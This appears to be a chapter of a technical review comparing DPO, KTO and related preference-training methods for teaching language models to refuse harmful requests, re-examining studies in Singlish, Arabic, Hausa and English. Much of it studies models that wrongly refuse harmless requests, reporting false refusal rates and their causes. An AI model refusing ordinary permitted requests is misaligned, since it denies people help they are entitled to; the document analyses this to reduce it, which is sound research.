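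Gorbatovski and colleagues think the difference comes from how the losses affect each prompt's average reward. In the two-letter example, BCO's shared shift is −0.65, and the threatening request's rewards are both below it, at −1.0 for the refusal and −1.5 for the letter. BCO pushes the refusal up with a strength of 0.587 and the letter down with a strength of 0.299, so training raises that prompt's average reward. The noise complaint's rewards are both above the shift, and training lowers their average by the same amount. DPO's two pushes are always equal, so they don't directly change the average.

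Adjusting these averages uses some of the model's capacity without improving any ranking. On an easy task the model has capacity to spare, and on a very hard one neither type of loss works well. The researchers therefore expect pairwise losses to have an advantage mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Their results fit this pattern, and they ran small controlled experiments to support it. However, they decided which tasks counted as easy or hard after seeing how the methods performed. They don't settle whether removing the differences between prompts is useful.

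Correcting a low average might be useful for teaching refusal. A low average for the threatening request means that both the refusal and the letter have lost probability to responses outside the training data, some of which could be harmful. A pointwise loss partly trains the model to reverse this shift. General benchmarks such as Arena-Hard would not show the benefit, even if refusals became more reliable.

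### Training on both kinds of data

A developer may have a few hundred carefully ranked pairs and many more single responses labelled good or bad. DPO, KTO and BCO all use the log-ratio as the reward, so one simple option is to add a DPO loss on the pairs to a KTO or BCO loss on the labelled responses. The developer would have to choose how much weight to give each loss.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, go further and use single responses that nobody has labelled, such as those collected for SFT. Their method, SSPO, uses the distributions of rewards for preferred and rejected responses in the ranked pairs to find the threshold that would misclassify the fewest of them. Unlabelled responses with rewards above the threshold count as good and the rest as bad. Training begins with the pairs alone and gradually gives more weight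 to these guessed labels, and the threshold changes as the policy does.

With Mistral-7B-Instruct, SSPO trained on 1% of the pairs in UltraFeedback (roughly 600) did better than strong existing methods trained on 10% (roughly 6,000). However, these counts exclude the large pool of unpaired responses that SSPO also learned from.

Lee and colleagues prove that a threshold can separate all preferred responses from all rejected ones with high probability, but the conditions are strict. To guarantee a 90% chance of separating 600 pairs when both groups have equal spread, their formula requires the average rewards to be about 8.7 standard deviations apart. Real rewards overlap much more. If they follow bell curves whose averages are two standard deviations apart, even the best threshold mislabels about 16% of responses. The method can still work with some wrong labels, but the proof doesn't explain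 why.

Refusals could be especially difficult for SSPO. Its reward is the average log-probability per token, without a reference model, and it applies one threshold to all prompts. Stock refusals use very predictable words, so they could score above the threshold after both harmful and harmless requests. SSPO would then label false refusals good and train the model to produce more of them. A developer could guard against this by including ranked pairs in which a helpful answer beats a refusal, and by checking a sample of the guessed labels on harmless prompts before training on the rest.

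## Does either method make a model refuse harmless requests?

Both methods can, because training a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it refuse some harmless ones too. The most direct comparison of KTO and DPO on this point is *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025). In that study, KTO produced far fewer false refusals, but mainly because its training data included harmless requests and DPO's did not.

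### KTO and DPO on Singlish

Lim and colleagues, from Singapore's GovTech agency and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, wanted to reduce toxic output in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. They started from SEA-Lion-v2.1-Instruct, a version of Llama 3 8B that could already follow instructions. They built prompts from templates and had GPT-4o write the refusals.

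Two classifiers scored the trained models' responses. One detected refusals, and the other, LionGuard, detected toxicity. Foo and Khoo (2025), who also worked on the Singlish study, present LionGuard as a moderation tool adapted to local content.

The team ran KTO and DPO with and without SFT beforehand. They also ran a control in which KTO, after SFT, used only the harmful prompts that DPO had used.

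| Training | Prompts in the KTO or DPO data | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Harmful only | 69.4% |
| KTO | Harmful and harmless | 3.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | Harmful only | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | Harmful and harmless | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO (control) | Harmful only | 30.6% |

The first four rows seem to strongly favour KTO. DPO's false refusal rate was about 20 times KTO's without SFT and 24 times KTO's after it. On harmful prompts, SFT followed by KTO raised the refusal rate from 9.3% in the untuned model to 99.6%, and lowered the share of responses that LionGuard scored as toxic from 50.5% to 8.7%.

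### KTO without the harmless examples

KTO's low false refusal rate appears to depend on the harmless examples in its training data. In the control, which left them out, the rate rose from 1.0% to 30.6%, higher than DPO's 24.0%. Removing the examples also made the dataset smaller, but less training would not normally make a model refuse more.

A simple model shows why the choice of loss might matter so little here. Suppose a policy can only refuse or comply, and write its log-odds of refusing, log(p/(1 − p)), as

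$$\text{log-odds of refusing} = \begin{cases} a & \text{for a harmless request} \\ a + b & \text{for a harmful request} \end{cases}$$

The number a measures the policy's general tendency to refuse, and b measures how much more it refuses when a request is harmful. If every training example has a harmful prompt, the loss depends only on a + b, so its gradient is the same for a and b. Each training step therefore raises both equally.

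If a policy starts out refusing 1% of harmless requests and 10% of harmful ones, reaching 99% on harmful requests means raising the log-odds of refusal by about 6.8 nats. If half of that increase comes from a, which applies to all prompts, the false refusal rate climbs from 1% to about 23%. The same calculation holds for DPO, KTO or any other loss when it is trained only on responses to harmful prompts. Adding harmless prompts with helpful answers lowers a, so more of the increase has to come from b, which applies only to harmful prompts.

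The example explains why KTO's reference point didn't prevent the false refusals, although real models have far more than two parameters and nothing guarantees an even split. The reference point is meant to discourage blunt changes, but KTO estimates it from the prompts in the training file. In the control those were all harmful, so the estimate contained no information about how the policy handled harmless requests.

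SFT can fail in the same way. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five models on refusals alone and tested them every few steps. Llama-3-8B went from refusing 10.4% of harmless prompts to refusing all of them within 10 steps, or 320 examples. Qwen2.5-7B took longer and was refusing 85.4% of them after 30 steps.

Mixing in harmless prompts with helpful answers restored some of the model's ability to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. With 70% harmless examples, Qwen2.5-7B refused 30.6% of the harmless test prompts. With 95%, it refused 18.8%, while its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell only from 96.0% to 92.0%. The amount of training varied between mixtures, so the exact effect of the ratio is uncertain, but the difference between having harmless examples and having none is much too large to be explained by this variation.

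Too much training can also cause false refusals. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), which compares DPO and KTO with other methods, found that false refusals rose steeply under PPO once the KL divergence passed 6.

In the Singlish study, Lim and colleagues did not train DPO with pairs on harmless prompts, such as a helpful answer ranked above a refusal, although the method allows it. They also ran the control only after SFT, so it is unclear how much of the larger difference in false refusal rates without SFT, 69.4% against 3.4%, came from the data. Running SFT first cut DPO's false refusal rate by nearly two thirds.

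The results therefore don't show that KTO is better at avoiding false refusals when both methods learn from the same prompts. DPO did slightly better in the only such comparison. KTO still has the practical advantage that its harmless examples don't have to come in pairs.

### Checking the study's figures

The Singlish study trained models with both methods at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a β of 0.1. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend ten times that rate for KTO on models of this size, including models that can already follow instructions. They recommend larger steps because KTO's rewards tend to be much smaller than DPO's. The study's rate is also the lowest recommended for KTO in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

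The low learning rate could have made KTO look better than it is, because a policy that has moved only a little from its starting point has had less opportunity to learn to refuse everything. This matters most for the 3.4% result, where no SFT stage came first. It doesn't explain the 1.0% result well, because the control also used KTO, presumably at the same learning rate, and ended up at 30.6%. A higher learning rate might still have changed either the 3.4% or the 1.0%.

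Lim and colleagues state in their abstract that their approach reduced Singlish toxicity by 99%. But the toxicity rate measured with LionGuard fell by only 83%, from 50.5% to 8.7%. The 99% matches the drop in the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse, from 90.7% to 0.4%.

After training, the refusal and toxicity rates add up to 108.3%. If both classifiers scored the same responses, they must also have disagreed about some of them, because at least 8.3% were classified as both refusals and toxic.

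Some of these could be scoring errors, where a moderation classifier marked a proper refusal as toxic because it repeated an offensive phrase from the prompt. Others could be real failures, where the response opened with a refusal and then produced the toxic text anyway. The totals don't show how many there are of each.

The 99% reduction is easier to defend if it refers to toxic responses that were not refusals. Before training, these made up at least 41.2% of all responses, since refusals could account for at most 9.3 points of the 50.5%. Afterwards they made up at most 0.4%, a fall of at least 99%. This is good evidence that the training worked, provided the refusal classifier was accurate, but it does not show that toxicity as LionGuard measured it fell by 99%.

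### What happened in other studies of pairs

Three studies from 2026 measured false refusals before and after DPO, but none tested KTO. Zbib and colleagues trained models for Arabic. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues) covered Hausa, a major West African language. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues) studied which parts of a model produce refusals and used ordinary DPO in English as a baseline.

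| Language and model | Harmless prompts in the pairs | False refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa, Qwen2.5-7B | No | 40.5% | 11.0% |
| English, Llama-3-8B | None described | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | None described | 5.2% | 34.8% |
| English, Mistral-7B | None described | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Arabic, ALLaM-7B | Yes | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| Arabic, Llama-3-8B | Yes | 22.0% | 31.3% |
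| Arabic, Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| Arabic, Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 18.6% | 13.7% |

Harmless prompts in the pairs don't fully explain the changes in the rate. If they did, the rate would rise in the first four rows and fall in the last four, but the Hausa model and the Arabic version of Llama don't follow that pattern.

#### English

Yu and colleagues took their pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with a safe response preferred to a harmful one. The false refusal rate on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest rose for all three models, but only Qwen's came near the Singlish results.

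Qwen also had the largest drop in harmful compliance. On XSTest's 200 harmful prompts, which are worded like the harmless ones, its rate fell from 61.5% to 1.0%, while Mistral's fell from 66.0% to 26.5% and Llama's from 64.5% to only 53.0%. Llama's low false refusal rate is therefore not much of an achievement, because the model still gave harmful answers to more than half of these prompts.

The preferred responses may also have helped keep false refusals down. Many safe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF give lawful advice instead of refusing outright, so the preferred response isn't always a refusal. Yu and colleagues also tried SFT on a separate set of plain refusals, and the false refusal rates were 18.8% for Llama, 28.4% for Qwen and 7.6% for Mistral. The rates for Llama and Mistral were higher than with DPO.

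Yu and colleagues found that the choice of parameters to train can matter as much as the data. They identified a small group of neurons that could produce refusals on its own. When they repeated DPO but updated only those neurons, Qwen's false refusal rate fell from 34.8% to 17.6%. When they instead updated the same number of randomly chosen neurons, it fell to 8.0%. None of the three versions complied with any request in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

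The narrower updates seem to have no drawback on HarmBench, but on the harmful XSTest prompts, the model with updates only to the refusal neurons gave harmful answers 36.0% of the time, against 1.0% for ordinary DPO. Much of the reduction in false refusals could therefore come from the model being less cautious about borderline prompts in general. Yu and colleagues don't report how updates to random neurons affected answers to the harmful XSTest prompts.

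#### Hausa

In a Hausa experiment, DPO seems to have reduced false refusals without any harmless training examples. Lemofouet and colleagues translated PKU-SafeRLHF records into Hausa, and people corrected 3,000 of them. After SFT on the corrected records, Qwen2.5-7B refused 40.5% of 200 harmless prompts, and DPO brought that down to 11.0%. When they added 7,000 uncorrected translations, the rate was 24.5% after SFT and again 11.0% after DPO. The harmless prompts came from a different dataset, Aya, and were used only for testing.

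But the untuned model had a false refusal rate of 9.6%, and DPO returned the model to roughly that state in other ways too:

| Model | False refusal rate | Helpfulness score | Language quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT on corrected data | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Lemofouet and colleagues interpret them as a trade-off in which SFT teaches a model how to refuse fluently and DPO teaches it when to refuse. Their examples suggest a simpler explanation, that DPO changed the model very little. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the SFT model said in Hausa that the user should not, while the untuned and DPO models both rambled about the shop. When asked about a Hausa food, the untuned and DPO models both switched to Chinese after the first word.

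DPO may have undone the SFT, or training may have started from the untuned model by mistake. Either would explain why the two models' outputs were so alike, and the fall in false refusals would then not mean that the model had become better at recognising harmless requests.

The refusal rates don't show whether either method makes the model refuse harmless requests, because all five versions of the model, including the untuned one, scored 100%. The AI judge sorted responses only into safe and unsafe, and text too garbled to be useful is usually harmless, so the ramble about the candle shop counted as a refusal.

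The false refusal rates have a problem of their own. The helpfulness judge labelled each response to a harmless prompt as helpful, partial or refused, and the score gives a partial answer half credit. If h, q and f are the three shares, the score is h + q/2. Since the shares add up to one,

$$f \;\ge\; 1 - 2\left(h + \frac{q}{2}\right)$$

The DPO model's score of 0.255 means that the judge marked at least 49% of its responses as refused, a label that also covered useless non-answers. The reported refusal rate of 11.0% must come from a different way of counting. The judge gave the same label to at least 64% of the SFT model's responses, so SFT may still have been worse, but the DPO model answered fewer than the nine in ten harmless prompts that the 11.0% rate implies.

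#### Arabic

The Arabic study is the best test of what the Singlish study left out, because half of its pairs had harmless prompts. Zbib and colleagues used 10,000 pairs that ranked a refusal above a harmful answer, with prompts translated from BeaverTails. They combined these with 10,000 pairs that had harmless prompts, in one of two versions. The first version ranked one helpful answer above another. The second ranked a helpful answer above a refusal, which trains the model directly against false refusals. The earlier table shows results for the second version.

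Zbib and colleagues tested the models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people. DPO reduced false refusals by about five percentage points for both Qwen models, made almost no difference to ALLaM, and increased them by nine points for Llama. The false refusal rate of a fifth model, Fanar, rose from 14.0% after SFT to 30.1% after DPO with the first version of the pairs. They could only estimate Fanar's rate with the second version.

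These changes came with changes in the refusal rate on harmful prompts. The log-odds from the simple model separate a general shift in caution from better discrimination. The general tendency is a, while b measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart:

| Model | Refusal rate after SFT | After DPO | b after SFT | b after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 92.3% | 88.1% | 4.1 | 3.6 |
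| Llama-3-8B | 92.8% | 96.2% | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.8% | 86.1% | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% | 89.5% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

On this measure, DPO made two of the models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B became less cautious about both kinds of request but no better or worse at telling them apart. Llama became more cautious about both, and its small gain in b is within sampling error. SFT had helped more, since the same four models had b values between 3.2 and 3.5 before it.

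Surprisingly, the two versions of the harmless pairs gave nearly the same results. Replacing the weaker of two helpful answers with a refusal changed the false refusal rate by one point or less for ALLaM and both Qwen models. For Llama, it raised the rate by three points, although it was meant to lower it.

One likely reason is that the harmless prompts came from a general collection, so the model could have learned not to refuse everyday requests, which it seldom refused anyway. The false refusals in the test probably involved prompts that share words with harmful ones, as the noise complaint does with the threat. Zbib and colleagues did not try harmless pairs built from such prompts. They also did not run DPO on the harmful pairs alone, so the harmless pairs may have prevented a much larger rise in false refusals.

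Some of the differences between models could be due to chance. Zbib and colleagues ran DPO on Llama three times with the first version of the pairs, changing only the order of the examples in the file. The false refusal rates were 28.3%, 29.5% and 74.8%. The software reshuffled the examples during training, so the order in the file may not have been the cause. A single DPO run can produce a high false refusal rate even with harmless pairs in the data, which is a reason for caution about the Singlish study's 69.4%.

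The scoring adds further uncertainty. An AI judge, Qwen3Guard, labelled the refusals, and Zbib and colleagues had people check 300 responses. On a balanced subset of those, the false refusal rate was 16.7% by the judge's labels and 23.3% by the human labels. That difference is larger than the improvement DPO brought to either Qwen model. It matters less for comparing a model before and after DPO if the judge makes the same errors both times, but nobody checked whether it does.

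The Arabic test also seems to have been much harder than the Singlish one. A model that refuses 99.6% of harmful prompts and 1.0% of harmless ones has a b of about 10, compared with about 4 for the best Arabic models. That difference is probably too large for KTO to explain, and it is more likely that the harmful and harmless Singlish prompts were easy to tell apart. If so, DPO might have matched KTO's 1.0% if its pairs had included some of the harmless prompts.

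## Which method holds up on harmful requests unlike those in training?

A model trained to refuse to write threatening letters should also refuse to help someone stalk a neighbour, even if no training example mentioned stalking. Researchers can test this by training on prompts from one source and testing on prompts from another. Four direct comparisons of DPO and KTO on such tests disagree. One found DPO far ahead, one found KTO slightly ahead on every model, and two found small or mixed differences.

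### A large lead for DPO

The largest gap appears in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a study led from Wrocław University of Science and Technology. The researchers ran SFT on LLaMA-7B, a model from early 2023, using ordinary instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. They then trained copies of the resulting model with DPO, KTO and PPO on a mixture of ordinary data and 10,796 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe response.

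This design avoids two problems from earlier comparisons. Both methods used harmless as well as harmful training prompts, unlike in the Singlish study. When one response is safe and the other unsafe, splitting the pair also gives KTO two correct labels.

The researchers tested the models on 2,465 other prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and on prompts from two safety datasets not used in training, 700 from BeaverTails and 1,000 from DataAdvisor. BeaverTails comes from the same university as PKU-SafeRLHF, so DataAdvisor probably differs more from the training data. Llama-3.1-70B judged each response against a safe reference answer. On a sample of responses, human experts agreed with its safety judgements 98.4% of the time.

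These are the harmful compliance rates at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model choose its most likely words nearly every time:

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |

At a temperature of 1.0, which allows more variety, none of these rates changed by more than three points.

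KTO did better than PPO on the familiar prompts, but it gave harmful answers to more than a third of the DataAdvisor prompts, while PPO gave them to almost none. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would have wrongly ranked KTO above PPO.

DPO's refusals were also better at offering guidance or an alternative. On DataAdvisor, they matched or beat the reference answers in this respect 55.7% of the time, compared with 16.5% for KTO. DPO's responses tended to be long, which probably helped.

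Models trained with either method refused few harmless requests. Across three sets of ordinary instructions, the false refusal rate was 0.4% to 2.2% for DPO and 0% to 1.5% for KTO. But these were requests such as estimating how long it takes to paint a room, which few models would refuse. The study didn't test harmless prompts that look dangerous, like the ones in XSTest, so its results don't show whether the DPO models' greater caution would also lead them to refuse the noise complaint.

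### Poor generalisation or too little training?

The unfamiliar prompts were also harder. The SFT model had no safety training to make one prompt set more familiar than another, yet its harmful compliance rate ranged from 17.4% to 91.4% across the sets. Prompt selection may explain part of this, because the researchers took the familiar test prompts from records in which both existing responses were safe, which probably favoured milder requests. Some of KTO's rise from 4.5% to 37.1% therefore comes from harder prompts.

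Comparing each method with the SFT model on the same prompts helps to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. The table shows how far each method lowered the log-odds of a harmful answer:

| | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction with DPO | 2.4 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Reduction with KTO | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| KTO's reduction as a share of DPO's | 63% | 49% | 48% |

On this scale, KTO was well behind DPO on the familiar prompts and only a little further behind on the others. This suggests that KTO changed the model less overall, and that its refusals did not generalise much worse than DPO's. The smaller change was enough for the familiar prompts, most of which the SFT model already handled safely, but not for DataAdvisor.

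The training settings could explain the smaller change. The researchers used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for both methods, which is twice the usual rate for DPO but a fifth of the rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest as a starting point for KTO. The researchers also set β to 0.5 for KTO and 0.1 for DPO, although Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend no more than 0.1 for KTO on larger models after SFT.

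A high β makes KTO stop learning from an example sooner. When a desirable refusal is 10 nats above the reference point, KTO gives it 79% of the maximum weight if β is 0.1, but less than 3% if β is 0.5. DPO with β at 0.1 still has 54% of its initial weight when the gap between two responses reaches 10 nats. KTO may therefore have almost stopped learning from many examples while DPO was still changing the model.

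The study describes tuning only for PPO, so KTO might have done much better with other settings. LLaMA-7B also had to learn refusal almost from scratch, whereas a developer today would usually start from a model that already refuses many harmful requests. The results are good evidence that DPO held up better with these settings, but weak evidence that it generalises better when both methods are well tuned.

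### A small lead for KTO across ten languages

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with chat models that were already fairly safe in English. Their method trains a model to respond in other languages as it would if it also had the question in English. They used DPO and KTO as baselines.

The training prompts were 2,800 safety questions from the XSafety dataset, in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. GPT-4o wrote one safe and one harmful response to each. The researchers then tested the models on 315 harmful prompts from MultiJail and 500 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each test used ten languages, six of which were not in the training data.

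This comparison is fairer to KTO in one respect, because the researchers tried five learning rates for every method, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, a range that includes the KTO paper's recommendation. They don't describe a similar search over β.

GPT-4o judged the responses. The attack success rates below count garbled or irrelevant answers as well as harmful ones, so they are higher than the harmful compliance rates would be.

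| Model | MultiJail: before | DPO | KTO | PKU-SafeRLHF: before | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.3% | 14.1% | 12.4% | 19.7% | 14.1% | 12.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21.7% | 19.5% | 18.7% | 22.1% | 18.9% | 18.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 22.0% | 18.7% | 17.8% | 21.9% | 19.4% | 18.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 21.2% | 8.4% | 7.0% | 15.8% | 8.6% | 5.1% |

KTO had the lower rate in all eight comparisons, but these covered only four models. If the methods were equally good, KTO would still have the lower rate on all four models one time in 16 by chance.

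The results give little sign that either method transfers better to new languages. On MultiJail, KTO's average lead was 1.0 percentage point in the four training languages and 1.1 points in five of the six others. The second figure excludes the sixth, Swahili, because it distorts the overall averages.

Both Qwen models failed on about 95% or more of the Swahili prompts after either kind of training. Many of these failures may have had little to do with safety. For one version of their own method on Qwen-3-8B, Qin and colleagues found that 57.1% of the Swahili responses were invalid and only 6.7% were harmful.

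For LLaMA-3-8B, Swahili accounts for most of KTO's lead. On the Swahili version of the PKU-SafeRLHF test, the attack success rate was 68.2% after DPO and 37.2% after KTO. Across the other nine languages, the rate averaged 2.2% after DPO and 1.7% after KTO.

KTO's better Swahili result may have come with a large loss of general ability. On MMMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge with four choices per question, LLaMA-3-8B's average score fell from 48.2% to 41.5% after DPO and to 33.8% after KTO. In Swahili it fell from 36.4% to 17.4% after DPO and to 9.4% after KTO.

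Random guessing would score about 25%, so both trained models must often have failed to give a usable answer in Swahili. They might have been refusing the exam questions, which could also explain why the KTO model gave fewer harmful answers in that language. The study doesn't report false refusal rates for DPO or KTO, so this is unconfirmed. Neither method reduced Qwen-3-8B's average score.

Qin and colleagues also had two newer models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, judge the PKU-SafeRLHF responses from two of the trained models:

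| Model | Judge | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | GPT-4o | 18.90% | 17.96% |
| Qwen-3-8B | GPT-5.5 | 14.85% | 15.72% |
| Qwen-3-8B | GLM-5.2 | 15.20% | 14.91% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | GPT-4o | 8.62% | 5.11% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | GPT-5.5 | 5.37% | 2.44% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | GLM-5.2 | 8.90% | 5.10% |

KTO leads on LLaMA-3-8B with all three judges. On Qwen-3-8B, DPO leads when GPT-5.5 is the judge, so the result there depends as much on the judge as on the method.

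### Two more comparisons

In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the methods with much less data. They translated 100 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF into six languages with Google Translate, which gave 700 pairs including the English ones. Besides MultiJail, they tested the models on AdvBench-X, a set of translated harmful instructions, and on CSRT, whose prompts mix several languages.

In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2024) trained Falcon 11B on far more data, 47,077 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. They tested the model on about 14,000 prompts from the ALERT benchmark and about 31,000 adversarial prompts, which use tricks such as misspellings or instructions to ignore safety rules.

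The table gives attack success rates, or the share of unsafe responses in the case of the ordinary ALERT prompts:

| Model | Test | Before | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail | 31.91% | 14.65% | 18.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench-X | 20.86% | 5.40% | 7.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CSRT | 18.10% | 5.71% | 7.31% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MultiJail | 10.95% | 10.64% | 10.37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench-X | 3.71% | 2.72% | 3.04% |
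| Gemma-2-9B | CSRT | 4.76% | 5.71% | 4.78% |
| Falcon 11B | ALERT | 35.58% | 0.70% | 1.33% |
| Falcon 11B | Adversarial ALERT | 45.60% | 1.04% | 1.11% |

DPO was clearly better on Llama-3.1-8B, but its lead came from the five non-English languages in MultiJail. In English, KTO's rate was 4.8% and DPO's was 6.3%. DPO's lead in the other languages is a little surprising, because Ethayarajh and colleagues expect KTO to cope better with noisy data, and machine translation adds noise. But their argument is about contradictory labels, and a badly translated refusal can still have the right label.

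On the MultiJail benchmark, Zhao and colleagues found that DPO beat KTO by 3.9 points on Llama-3.1-8B, while Qin and colleagues found that KTO beat DPO by 1.5 points on the closely related LLaMA-3-8B. The studies used different training data, different languages and probably different settings, any of which could have affected which method did better.

In the Falcon study, KTO generalised well to prompts from a new source. Its rate of unsafe responses on ALERT was 1.33%, far below the 31% and 37% in the Wrocław study. Alami and colleagues used more than four times as many safety pairs than that study did, and a larger, newer model. KTO did better than DPO against jailbreaks, which tell the model to ignore its rules (attack success rates of 1.86% for KTO and 3.05% for DPO). DPO did better against adversarial suffixes, misleading text added to the end of a prompt (1.42% for KTO and 0.70% for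 DPO).

But Alami and colleagues did not measure false refusals, so over-refusal could account for some of these low rates. Both methods also scored so close to perfect that the tests can barely distinguish them.

DPO can fail to generalise too. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to teach refusal to small Brazilian Portuguese models with DPO, none of which stopped them from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the pairs ranked good refusals above the model's own harmful answers. The training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. The sample is small, so the true refusal rate could have been as high as about 17%. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to rank the responses in its training pairs correctly and continue to write other harmful answers.

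### Training for safety in a separate stage

A developer can also use both methods on the same model. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) introduces SACPO, which trains a model for one goal at a time, such as helpfulness and then safety. Each stage can use DPO or KTO with its own dataset.

The formula for the best policy shows why this can work. Suppose a developer wants to maximise a helpfulness reward r plus λ times a safety reward s, with the usual KL penalty of strength β. Apart from the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one, the best policy is

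$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \Big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\Big]\; e^{\,\lambda s(x,y)/\beta}$$

The part in brackets is the best policy for helpfulness alone. The developer can therefore train for helpfulness first, make the result the new reference model, and then train for safety with a KL penalty of β/λ. In theory, this gives the same policy as training for both goals at once. A larger λ weakens the second penalty, which lets safety training move the model further.

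The result assumes that each stage finds its best policy exactly, which real training doesn't do. On models with 7 billion parameters, SACPO improved both helpfulness and harmlessness more than Safe RLHF, a method based on reinforcement learning. That comparison supports training in stages, but it doesn't show whether KTO or DPO works better for the safety stage.

Using two stages is practical for refusal training because each stage can use a different kind of data. A developer could run DPO on existing pairs ranked for helpfulness, then KTO on responses labelled safe or unsafe. The safety stage would still need harmless prompts.

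### Are the differences larger than chance?

Chance can affect these comparisons. A different sample of test prompts would give slightly different rates, and a second training run with the same settings would produce a slightly different model.

The Wrocław study used enough test prompts to rule out the choice of prompts as the explanation for its results. DPO led by 18.6 points on BeaverTails and 34.5 points on DataAdvisor, or about 9 and 21 standard errors. In Qin and colleagues' study, KTO's leads on Qwen-3-8B were only about one standard error, even if every response is treated as independent, so they could easily come from the choice of prompts.

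Variation between training runs is harder to assess, because the main results in all four comparisons are single figures with no measure of spread across repeated runs. Qin and colleagues' other experiments give some idea of how sensitive the results are. When they limited DPO to 30 minutes of training on 90% of the questions, LLaMA-3-8B's attack success rate on MultiJail rose from 8.4% to 11.1%. When Qwen3-32B wrote the training responses instead of GPT-4o, DPO's rate for Qwen-3-8B on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 18.9% to 21.3%. Both changes are larger than the gap between DPO and KTO on the same model and test.

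The starting model can matter even more. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), running DPO after an SFT stage instead of directly on the original instruction-tuned model reduced the rate of harmful responses by 8 to 10 percentage points. Outside the Wrocław study, most differences between KTO and DPO are much smaller, so they are a poor basis for choosing a method.

The Wrocław gaps are probably too large to come from ordinary variation between runs, but a single bad run could still produce a gap that large. In the Arabic experiments, one of three nearly identical DPO runs had a false refusal rate about 45 points above the other two. If KTO's harmful compliance rate can vary as much, even the 34.5-point gap on DataAdvisor could be due in large part to one bad run.

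## What makes KTO training unstable, and what steadies it?

The logs of an unstable KTO run often show rewards swinging up and down instead of settling, KL divergence jumping within a few steps, or good responses becoming less likely along with bad ones. Sometimes the logs look normal, and the instability appears only when a small change in settings produces a very different model. The reference point z0 is an obvious possible cause, because KTO estimates it from a handful of mismatched prompts and responses and then uses it for every record in the microbatch.

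### How an error in z0 spreads

An error in z0 never reverses the direction of training. KTO still pushes good responses up and bad ones down, but the strength of the pushes changes, and it changes unevenly. Suppose that the refusal of the threatening request has a log-ratio of +20 and the threatening letter has one of −20, with β at 0.1 and both weights at 1:

| Estimate of z0 | Upward push on the refusal | Downward push on the letter | Refusal's push relative to the letter's |
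|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.149 | 0.070 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 0.235 | 0.011 | 22 |
| 65 | 0.011 | 0.0002 | 53 |

If the correct value is 5 but the estimate is 25, the push toward the refusal grows by more than half, while the push away from the letter shrinks by 84%, so the model almost stops learning to avoid the letter. With an estimate of 65, it learns very little from either. Underestimates do less damage in this example because the estimate can't go below zero.

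An overestimate of z0 could also grow during training. It strengthens the updates toward refusals, which makes stock refusals more likely after every harmful prompt, including those in the mismatched pairs that KTO uses to estimate z0. The estimate then rises further and strengthens the updates again, until z0 is so far above the refusals' rewards that the updates fade.

### Small and one-sided batches

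The fewer records KTO processes in each step, the noisier the estimate. Suppose the log-ratios of mismatched pairs follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20 nats, so the correct z0 is zero:

| Records per step | Standard error of the average | Average z0 after the floor at zero | Chance that all labels match, if half are bad | Chance that all labels match, if 90% are bad |
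|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.1 | 5.6 | 50% | 82% |
| 4 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 12.5% | 66% |
| 8 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 0.8% | 43% |
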